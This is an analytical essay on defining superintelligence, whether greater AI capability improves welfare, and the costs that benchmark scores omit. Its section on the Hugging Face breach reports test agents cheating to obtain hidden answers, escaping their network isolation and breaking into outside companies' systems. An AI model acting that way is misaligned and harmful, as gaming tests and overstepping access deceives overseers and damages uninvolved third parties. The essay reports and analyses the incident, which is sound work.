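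One problem with defining superintelligence by benefit alone is that the vaccine scheduler would qualify, even though it cannot hold a conversation or add up a restaurant bill. Neither Suleyman nor Russell proposes such a definition. But benefit is still a good measure of the scheduler's value. A health ministry choosing between the scheduler and a world-class mathematical model should almost certainly buy the scheduler.

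A definition that requires both great capability and benefit to human welfare would exclude a highly capable but dangerous system and also a modest program that does a great deal of good. This is a serious weakness, because anyone deciding whether to ban or fund a system would have to assess its capability and its benefit separately.

The model used in two countries shows that benefit depends on how a system is used as much as on the system itself. Suppose we add up the effects of the same software in both countries. It gives 10 million people in the first an extra year of healthy life each, but takes two years each from 4 million people in the second, for a total gain of 2 million years. If the second government then doubled the number of people it harmed, the total would become a loss of 6 million years, and the model would stop being superintelligent under a benefit criterion, although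 its code had not changed. And if humanist superintelligence must *always* serve people, as Suleyman writes in his essay, the model never qualified, because it harmed people in the second country from the start.

Russell's definition raises the same question, because "our" objectives could be those of either government or of the dissidents. Benefit can still be a good aim, but these difficulties are reasons to describe benefit in terms of particular uses and the people they affect, and to keep a separate word for what the model can do.

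### Dropping the single goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer researchers not to organise their field around any single grand goal. They write mainly about AGI, but much of their argument applies to superintelligence too. They argue that a shared term creates an illusion of consensus when the people using it want different things. It also creates what they call generality debt, where a developer who promises a general tool can put off deciding whom it is for, what it should do for them and how to test it under normal conditions. Because the pursuit of AGI now takes enormous computing power, a few rich companies largely control the field's direction.

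Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and involving more people in choosing them. Instead of trying to "achieve AGI", one group might try to reduce missed cases of sepsis in rural hospitals, with advice from nurses and patients, while another worked on proving mathematical theorems. Pursuing a variety of goals also reduces the risk of backing the wrong idea. They recall that researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's AI, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which turned out to be a bubble.

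Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that a careful definition of AGI would avoid the confusion, and they credit Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, with avoiding some of it. But they note that people often want AGI as a goal because it offers one unifying vision, which is hard to combine with pursuing many goals. They also doubt that careful researchers can undo the hype already attached to the term.

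Russell's essay contains a stronger reply. He thinks general-purpose AI could do far more good than any collection of narrow systems, because one system could apply everything people know to whatever needed doing. He calculates that raising everyone to a living standard Americans would consider respectable would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. This estimates what success would be worth, and he sets politics and economics aside when describing how machines might achieve it. The argument still gives people who care only about benefit a reason to pursue generality, which a long list of specific goals might leave out.

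If researchers want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings". A sceptic could say that this repeats the original mistake, since people disagree about benefit at least as much as about intelligence. A hedonist and someone who values friendship for its own sake could both accept this goal and still build very different companion chatbots. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose settling such disputes through open deliberation that includes the people affected. They also point out that we already have ways to test whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers.

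This answer works well where the theories of welfare agree. Researchers trying to reduce measles deaths among children can tell whether they are succeeding without a theory of welfare, while those trying to build AGI may disagree about whether they already have. The answer works less well for the companion chatbot, where a vote might decide what to build but leave open who is right about welfare.

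This argument is about what researchers should aim for. Even if every laboratory gave up superintelligence as a goal, regulators would still need a word for it, at least to check that nobody had built it.

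## Whether greater capability brings greater welfare

Even if "superintelligence" doesn't mean something beneficial, greater capability might still be so likely to improve people's lives that anyone who cared about welfare should build the most capable system possible. The strongest case for this has five premises:

1. Human intelligence produced the great gains in health and income of the past two centuries.
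2. More intelligence would produce more gains of this kind.
3. People will direct that intelligence to human ends.
4. The gains will reach people and make their lives better.
5. The gains will exceed the losses and risks.

The argument's conclusion, that greater capability is a good guide to greater welfare, depends on all five premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. At 95% each, the chance is 77%. Someone could therefore find every premise likely and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

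### Past gains in health and income

Worldwide life expectancy at birth has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to roughly 73 today. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) reports that income per person in the United States has grown about 18-fold since 1870. American living standards are now around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most humans did for most of history. These gains required people to work out how to make things like vaccines, fertiliser and electric motors, and no other species has done anything similar.

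But human brains hardly changed during this period. People in 1700 were presumably born about as clever as we are, yet many of their children died before the age of five. Intelligence alone therefore cannot explain why the gains came when they did. Printing, scientific societies, coal and governments able to build sewers also contributed. Such gains require intelligence, but more intelligence won't produce them where the other necessary conditions are missing.

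A defender can reply that the total amount of thinking matters more than how clever each person is. That total rose as populations grew and more people went to school and into research, and AI would raise it much further. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the size of the gains that additional thinking would bring today.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. To estimate what they could achieve, he considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a cleverer scientist, just as an air force that has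 run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots.

He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a brilliant forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
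- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

Amodei still expects greater intelligence to speed up biology a great deal. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

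Steps that AI can't speed up could limit the benefits of greater capability. Suppose a drug programme takes ten years: eight years of work that AI can do, such as designing the molecule, and two years of waiting to see what happens to patients. If AI did its share instantly, the programme would take two years, making it five times faster. If AI did its share only ten times faster, the programme would take 2.8 years. Going from ten times faster to infinitely fast therefore saves less than ten months, even if the difference would look large on a test.

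Better design could also make more trials succeed. If the success rate rose from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would still take two years to test.

Economists call steps like the trial bottlenecks or weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model total output $Y$ as a combination of the outputs $Y_i$ of many tasks:

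$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is assumed to be less than 1, which makes every task essential. With two tasks and $\sigma = 1/2$, the formula becomes $Y = 1/(1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2)$. When both tasks have an output of 1, total output is 0.5. Raising the first task's output to 10 increases the total to 0.91, and raising it to infinity increases the total only to 1, the output of the other task. The drug programme follows the same formula because its total time is the sum of the times its steps take.

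Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had improved just as much. This suggests that an AI that learns a new kind of work may add more to productivity than one that gets better at work AI already does. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks had been automated and when.

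In their model, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They warn that these numbers may change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts faster automation and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

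Both sides can accept that bottlenecks exist and still disagree about how long they will last. Amodei expects that AI will get around many of them over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he gives no reason for AI to stay near the level of the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks diminishing returns will limit the effect. He may be right about drug trials, since even a far cleverer system could not make five years of side effects appear in a week, though it might find a blood test that predicted them.

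### Whose ends

Companies have a strong reason to make AI do what their customers want, since customers can stop paying. Amodei says market forces make many of AI's benefits seem inevitable unless its risks prevent them. He has a commercial interest in this view, but most inventions people have paid for seem to have been useful to them.

One objection is that a highly capable system may pursue goals of its own, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. In his list of limits, Amodei assumes that the system respects laws and avoids harming people. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that the level of AI that worries him is the same one he expects to bring the benefits.

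Even a perfectly obedient system would serve conflicting ends, like the model that one government used to find disease outbreaks and another used to find dissidents. For greater capability to bring greater welfare, beneficial uses have to outweigh harmful ones. They seem to have done so for most past technologies, though largely because of police, courts and safety rules.

### Income and happiness

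New technology usually benefits far more people than just its inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

However, workers can wait a long time for their share. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later caught up because factories still needed workers. If AI could do nearly all work, many people might have to rely on cheaper goods, shares in companies or government payments.

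Even if everyone gets richer, they may not become happier. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer after the Second World War. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so doubling your income may make you feel rich, but not if everyone else's doubles too. Another is that people get used to what they have.

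Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. People in richer countries reported greater satisfaction with their lives, and they found no income above which the relationship disappeared. Satisfaction rose roughly with the logarithm of income, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year added about as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. They also found that happiness had generally risen with economic growth, although the United States was an exception. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that happiness and income move together over booms and recessions, but not over periods of ten years or more.

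Researchers have also disputed whether individuals become happier as their incomes rise. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, though their overall rating of their lives kept improving. Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 2021. When he and Kahneman reanalysed the data together, they found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. This is good evidence against a general plateau, but it doesn't show what happens when a whole country grows richer.

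Stevenson and Wolfers seem to have the stronger case about differences between countries, while the effect of long-run growth is still uncertain. Even if they are right about both, the gain in satisfaction depends heavily on who receives the extra income. Suppose ten people earn $50,000 each and AI adds $250,000 to their combined income. If they share it equally, each person's income rises by half, and the logarithms of their incomes rise by about 4.1 in total. If one person takes it all, the total rises by only 1.8. The economy grows by 50% in both cases, but if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, equal sharing produces more than twice as much extra satisfaction.

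None of this casts much doubt on the value of better health, because a parent whose child survives malaria benefits regardless of how the neighbours are doing.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

A technology that makes people richer could still be a bad gamble if it might kill everyone. The dangers may also arrive before the largest gains. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains require machines to take over most weak links, whereas breaking a single link can do enormous damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not run the economy, but it might help someone hack the financial system.

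In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off, and the 10% is generous, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

He compares the two using the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

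$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption is $v = u(c)/(u'(c)c)$, where $c$ is a person's annual consumption, $u(c)$ is the utility of living that year, and $u'(c)$ is the extra utility from a little more consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, so $v$ is about 6. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the annual risk multiplied by $v$ is less than the growth rate. With a 1% annual risk and 10% growth, it is worthwhile at first, because 1% × 6 is only 6%. But $v$ rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. They should stop using AI when $v$ reaches 10.

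How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, utility is $7 - 1/c$, with today's consumption counted as 1. Today's utility is 6, doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

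Jones's richer model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. It also allows for medical advances that halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
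| $\gamma$ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| $\gamma$ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If consumption without AI stayed at today's level forever, raising utility from 6 to 7 would be worth a one-in-seven risk. But people would get 2% richer each year even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

In the model, longer lives make much larger risks acceptable because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not have sharply diminishing returns. An AI that cures diseases could therefore justify far more risk than one that only makes people richer.

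The choice of $\gamma$ is hard to settle. The pattern that Stevenson and Wolfers found resembles $\gamma$ = 1, the value at which enormous risks are worth taking in Jones's model, so evidence that happiness rises with income makes the gamble look better. But a satisfaction score is not utility, and it doesn't measure what risks to their lives people would accept. At $\gamma$ = 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing, and many economists use higher values.

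*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* notes that the calculation takes the position of a total utilitarian planner, who adds up everyone's welfare, and that society may not be able to decide collectively about AI. When Jones gives more weight to the future, with $\gamma$ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does not reduce deaths, but rises to 91% if it halves the death rate. The 91% figure is high partly because fewer deaths with the same birth rate make the population grow faster, and the planner counts the additional people as a benefit. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and concedes that many would disagree. His models leave out safety research that could lower the risk during a delay.

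### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He accounts for safety research and for the people who die while it continues, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people alive now and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

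If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk $x$ of killing everyone is below about 97%, since $(1-x) \times 1400$ must exceed 40. Launching at a 96% risk would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56, although everyone would almost certainly die immediately.

This threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added just 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33%. A 20-year delay in the new medicine would matter much less. About 39% of people would die before it arrived, at his assumed death rate, but the threshold would fall only to about 95%.

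When waiting is possible, Bostrom's model balances the deaths during a delay against the fall in risk. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years, which brings the risk down to about 19%. Another year's research would lower the risk by roughly two percentage points. During that year, 2.5% of people would die of other causes, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. Waiting the extra year would therefore lose about as many lives as it saved.

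Bostrom then lets people value distant years less, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and gives each extra year slightly less value as lives get longer. The results, from an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, change less than one might expect:

| Initial risk | Best delay if research cuts risk by 10% a year | Risk at launch | Best delay if it cuts risk by 50% a year | Risk at launch |
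|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 17.9% | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 20.6% | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 80% | 12.5 years | 21.4% | 4.2 years | 4.2% |

If research makes no progress, it is best to launch immediately when the initial risk is 50% and never to launch when it is 80%.

He also expects safety research to progress fastest once people can study the finished system. He therefore suggests developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. But he warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less scrupulous developers, or let computing power build up and cause a jump in capability when the pause ended. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

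People would not all want superintelligence launched on the same date. Someone of 85 may have no other chance of a longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, because poor and sick people have less to lose and often less time left.

The most important criticism of Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. Commenters argue that this choice largely determines the paper's answer. One commenter imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. Most people would consider this a catastrophe, but if only the welfare of existing people counts, little has gone wrong. Bostrom replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated view and is worth studying separately.

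In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also objects that most people care about more than how long and how well they live. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss. Requiring consent seems right, because a surgeon who correctly calculates that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient.

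Reducing the risk of deploying AGI might also encourage more developers to deploy it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that it is in the interest of selfish developers who value their own survival to take larger risks than would be best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques may therefore not always make extinction less likely, since a developer who had been too afraid to launch might go ahead.

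### When capability is evidence of welfare

A gain in capability is good evidence of a gain in welfare when a lack of capability was the main obstacle. Suppose the staff at one clinic have plenty of medicine but can't tell which of two fevers a child has, while the staff at another can identify the fever but have run out of medicine. A system that diagnoses fevers more accurately could save children in the first clinic but probably none in the second, even though its test score is the same in both.

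The evidence that greater capability brings greater welfare is also stronger when the gain goes to people who are ill or poor, since an extra dollar or an hour saved probably matters less to people who already have plenty. It is stronger, too, when a mistake would be limited enough for people to notice and correct. For example, a faulty diagnostic tool can do serious harm, but the clinic can stop using it.

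With superintelligence, people might not be able to correct a mistake. Past technologies are a poor guide because very few could have killed everyone. Jones observes that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it could raise living standards most. A higher capability score may therefore be evidence of both a larger possible benefit and a larger possible disaster, and we would need to know how well people could control the system before expecting it to improve their lives.

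## Costs that performance scores leave out

A system that solves more cases than another may still be the worse one to use. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customer queries, and solving each one is worth $10. System A solves more than system B, but it costs more to run and does more harm to people outside the company.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 95,000 | 90,000 |
| Value of solved cases | $950,000 | $900,000 |
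| Running costs | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm to others | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Net value | $690,000 | $830,000 |

A performance test would rank A first, but B is worth $140,000 more, because A's extra 5,000 solutions are worth $50,000 but add $190,000 in costs. A would be better overall if each solution were worth more than $38, because 5,000 × $38 = $190,000. The insurer pays the running costs but not the harm, so it would prefer A if each solution were worth more than $30. If the true value is between $30 and $38, the insurer will choose A although B does more good overall.

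We also need to know what would have happened without either system. Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which compares a system's counterfactual contribution to flourishing with its resources, risks and opportunity costs. Suppose the insurer's staff would have solved 80,000 cases anyway, at a cost the insurer pays regardless. A then adds 15,000 solutions worth $150,000 but costs $260,000, a net loss of $110,000. B adds solutions worth $100,000 and costs $70,000, so it is still worth having.

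Ruan and colleagues also want safeguards that keep a gain in one place from hiding a serious loss in another. A's $60,000 of harm could be a minor nuisance spread across thousands of people or the loss of one family's savings.

### Running costs

The buyer usually pays the cost of running a system as part of the price, but investors cover some of it when the provider sells at a loss. This cost is also the easiest to measure, because a tester can count the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and multiply by the price per token. ARC Prize publishes a cost per task alongside its scores, but many benchmark results include only scores.

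*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running several benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. But running the most capable models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

Both trends are possible because newer models often use far more tokens. If tokens become five times cheaper and the best new model uses 20 times as many, each answer costs four times as much. The best performance therefore becomes more expensive even as last year's performance becomes much cheaper. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on an ARC-AGI test.

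Falling prices could eventually make A better to use than B, even if neither system's capabilities changed. If both systems' running costs fell at the same rate and nothing else changed, A would overtake B when those costs were 15 times lower. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found, this would take 14 to 20 months.

A rising score may also partly reflect higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that performance improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on tests of mathematics and software. They recommend that evaluators publish prices with their results, which seems an easy improvement. Those prices would still leave out the wages of people who check a system's answers and correct its mistakes, which might exceed the cost of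 the tokens.

### Energy, water and emissions

A company that runs a data centre pays for its electricity and can pass that cost on to customers. Its prices are less likely to cover the damage from the resulting emissions or all the effects on other users of the same grid.

According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or roughly 3% of global demand. These totals include data centres that mostly do work other than AI, such as storing bank records. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. Total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

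The IEA estimates that a simple text query to an AI typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time, and that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Read alone, the first set of figures may make every question seem extravagant, and the second may make AI's energy use seem trivial. Total energy use depends on the number and type of requests as well as on efficiency. Generating video or carrying out a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

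Suppose the energy needed for a simple query falls to a tenth, but people make five times as many requests, and 1% of all requests are now long tasks that each use 1,000 times as much energy as a simple query now does. Total consumption would rise to about five and a half times its original level, and the long tasks would account for about nine-tenths of it.

A person deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe therefore needs the energy per query, while an engineer planning power stations needs the total. To compare systems A and B, we would need to know how much energy each uses on the insurer's cases. Companies rarely publish such figures, and the IEA calls for more systematic disclosure.

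Data centres' total electricity use can seem large or small depending on the area it covers. They will use only a small share of the world's electricity in 2030, but they accounted for half of the growth in American demand in 2025, according to an IEA finding reported by Oil & Gas 360. A town next to several new data centres may face a much greater change than the country or the world as a whole.

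The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. People everywhere, including future generations, bear the resulting damage unless a carbon tax or similar charge makes the operator pay for it. The damage is harder to estimate than the emissions. At $50 a tonne, it would be $17.5 billion a year, and at $200 a tonne, it would be $70 billion.

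Data centres can also raise or lower their neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year, which customers share in proportion to their use. If a data centre increases total use by a fifth and the grid has spare capacity, the fixed cost per unit falls by about 17%. If the grid instead has to spend another $40 million a year to supply the data centre, that cost rises by about 17%. The IEA notes that policymakers can decide who pays for such upgrades, so the price of AI could include some of this cost.

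Many data centres also use water for cooling, as do many of the power stations that supply them. Operators may pay for the water, but the price often doesn't reflect how scarce it is. Taking a litre from a town in a drought does more harm than taking one from a large lake, so a global total is a poor measure of the damage. Some cooling methods save water by using more electricity, so a company can improve its figure for either one by making the other worse.

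### Data workers and young applicants

AI companies depend on people who label examples, rate answers and identify material that a model should avoid. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that an OpenAI contractor in Kenya had paid workers between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text that included descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Some of the workers said the job had left them mentally scarred.

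The price of an AI system includes these workers' wages, but it includes the psychological harm only if employers pay enough to compensate for it or provide effective treatment. A worker might reasonably prefer the job to the alternatives and still be harmed by it. The total harm is hard to measure, partly because AI companies often hire through contractors and don't publish how many people do this work.

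AI may harm other people by doing work they would have been hired to do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations by how much of their work language models could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. That left employment in the first group 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

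They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, as we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff.

The table shows how far youth employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, among firms with records going back to 2018. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the estimate changes when the comparison accounts for some of these differences.

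| What the comparison adjusts for | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

With all three adjustments, the shortfall is no longer statistically significant. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. Or it may be a mistake to adjust for education, because language models may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in college. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only 2.2 percentage points in a government survey, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

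Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. New employees may learn less when experienced colleagues are at home, which gives firms a reason to hire people who already know the job. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and to remote work, considered separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

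The two explanations are hard to separate because they mostly apply to the same occupations. The newsletter *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports a correlation of 0.77 between them. It also notes that the junior share of new hires had already fallen by about five percentage points when ChatGPT launched, which AI could hardly explain.

The most informative occupations are those that AI could affect but that mostly can't be done from home, such as receptionist and bank teller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, even among jobs of this kind, youth employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as the payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement may be due to the two studies using different data and identifying junior workers differently,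 one by role and the other by age.

Cappelli, who doubts both explanations, objects in Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler measured remote work only indirectly and AI use even less well. He says employers tell him that AI is mainly an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes they wanted anyway. If he is right, AI did not cause most of the gap.

We can measure the gap in the payroll data fairly well, but not how much of it AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, an applicant might lose less than the salary she missed, because she might find other work. But she might also miss the training that a first job provides, which could reduce her earnings for years. The price of an AI system includes none of these losses, though some of them may become savings for the employer or its customers.

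### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. The agents had to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, while looking for ways to pass the test, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group.

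When the agents broke into another company, most of them had already obtained the hidden answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grading software to also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion brought "no improvement on evaluation score". Someone looking only at the scores could not have detected it.

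Hugging Face had to handle much of the clean-up. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, though the company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. Its staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, so people with no connection to OpenAI's test had to do some of the work.

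Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total harm. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for computing resources and greater transparency instead of damages, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. A claim for damages would have required someone to estimate the losses.

Better figures exist for OpenAI's own costs. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the company had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate the incident. Experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case it gave up some research instead of spending more money. By late July the company had found four other services that its agents had breached.

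OpenAI has since introduced stronger safeguards, which it expects to increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20% on average, according to Fortune (2026). The company said they were not a direct reaction to this incident alone. Such safeguards shift part of an external cost to the developer, which can include it in its prices.

Suppose system A's provider could prevent all $60,000 of the harm the system does to others by spending another $40,000 on running it. A's net value would rise from $690,000 to $710,000. But the provider would pay the $40,000 while other people gained the $60,000, so it might not spend the money unless the law made it responsible for the harm. A columnist at ITWeb warns that saying an AI system has "gone rogue" can obscure the responsibility of the people who gave it its access and permissions.

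Testing for dangerous abilities in isolation, as Morris and colleagues suggest, is still sensible, but isolation can fail, and a test can then harm people even if the developer never releases the system. The breach did far less damage than the catastrophes that worry many researchers, but it still harmed people.

### Replies to the complaint about costs

Defenders of capability measures can reply that these measures were never meant to account for costs, so leaving them out is not a flaw. Subtracting the cost of electricity from a model's mathematics score, for example, would make it a less informative measure of the model's mathematical ability. Publishing the score and the costs separately would be better, because people could then weigh them for their own purposes.

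This reply is right about harm to others, which usually depends on where and how people use a system. A tester can't know how much harm system A will do to an insurer's customers. But the reply is weaker on running costs. If a developer can raise a score by spending more on each answer, the spending limit is one of the test's conditions, and we need to know it to understand the score. The reply also doesn't justify a buyer choosing a system by its score alone.

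A second reply is that performance scores also leave out benefits to third parties. Suppose each customer query the insurer solves also saves someone else, such as a doctor waiting for payment, $30 worth of trouble. Each solution is then worth $40 in total, above the $38 threshold, so A is again the better system. Counting harm to outsiders but not their gains would lead to choosing the wrong system.

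After a breach, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company estimates that AI let it do in hours work that would usually take days. No test score for GLM-5.2 includes the value of that help. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. A safeguard that protects some outsiders can therefore hinder others.

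The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption, if people overcome the obstacles to adopting them. This is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity that data centres are expected to use in 2030. The comparison is rough because the savings include fuels as well as electricity, and they may not be achieved. The IEA also estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the savings.

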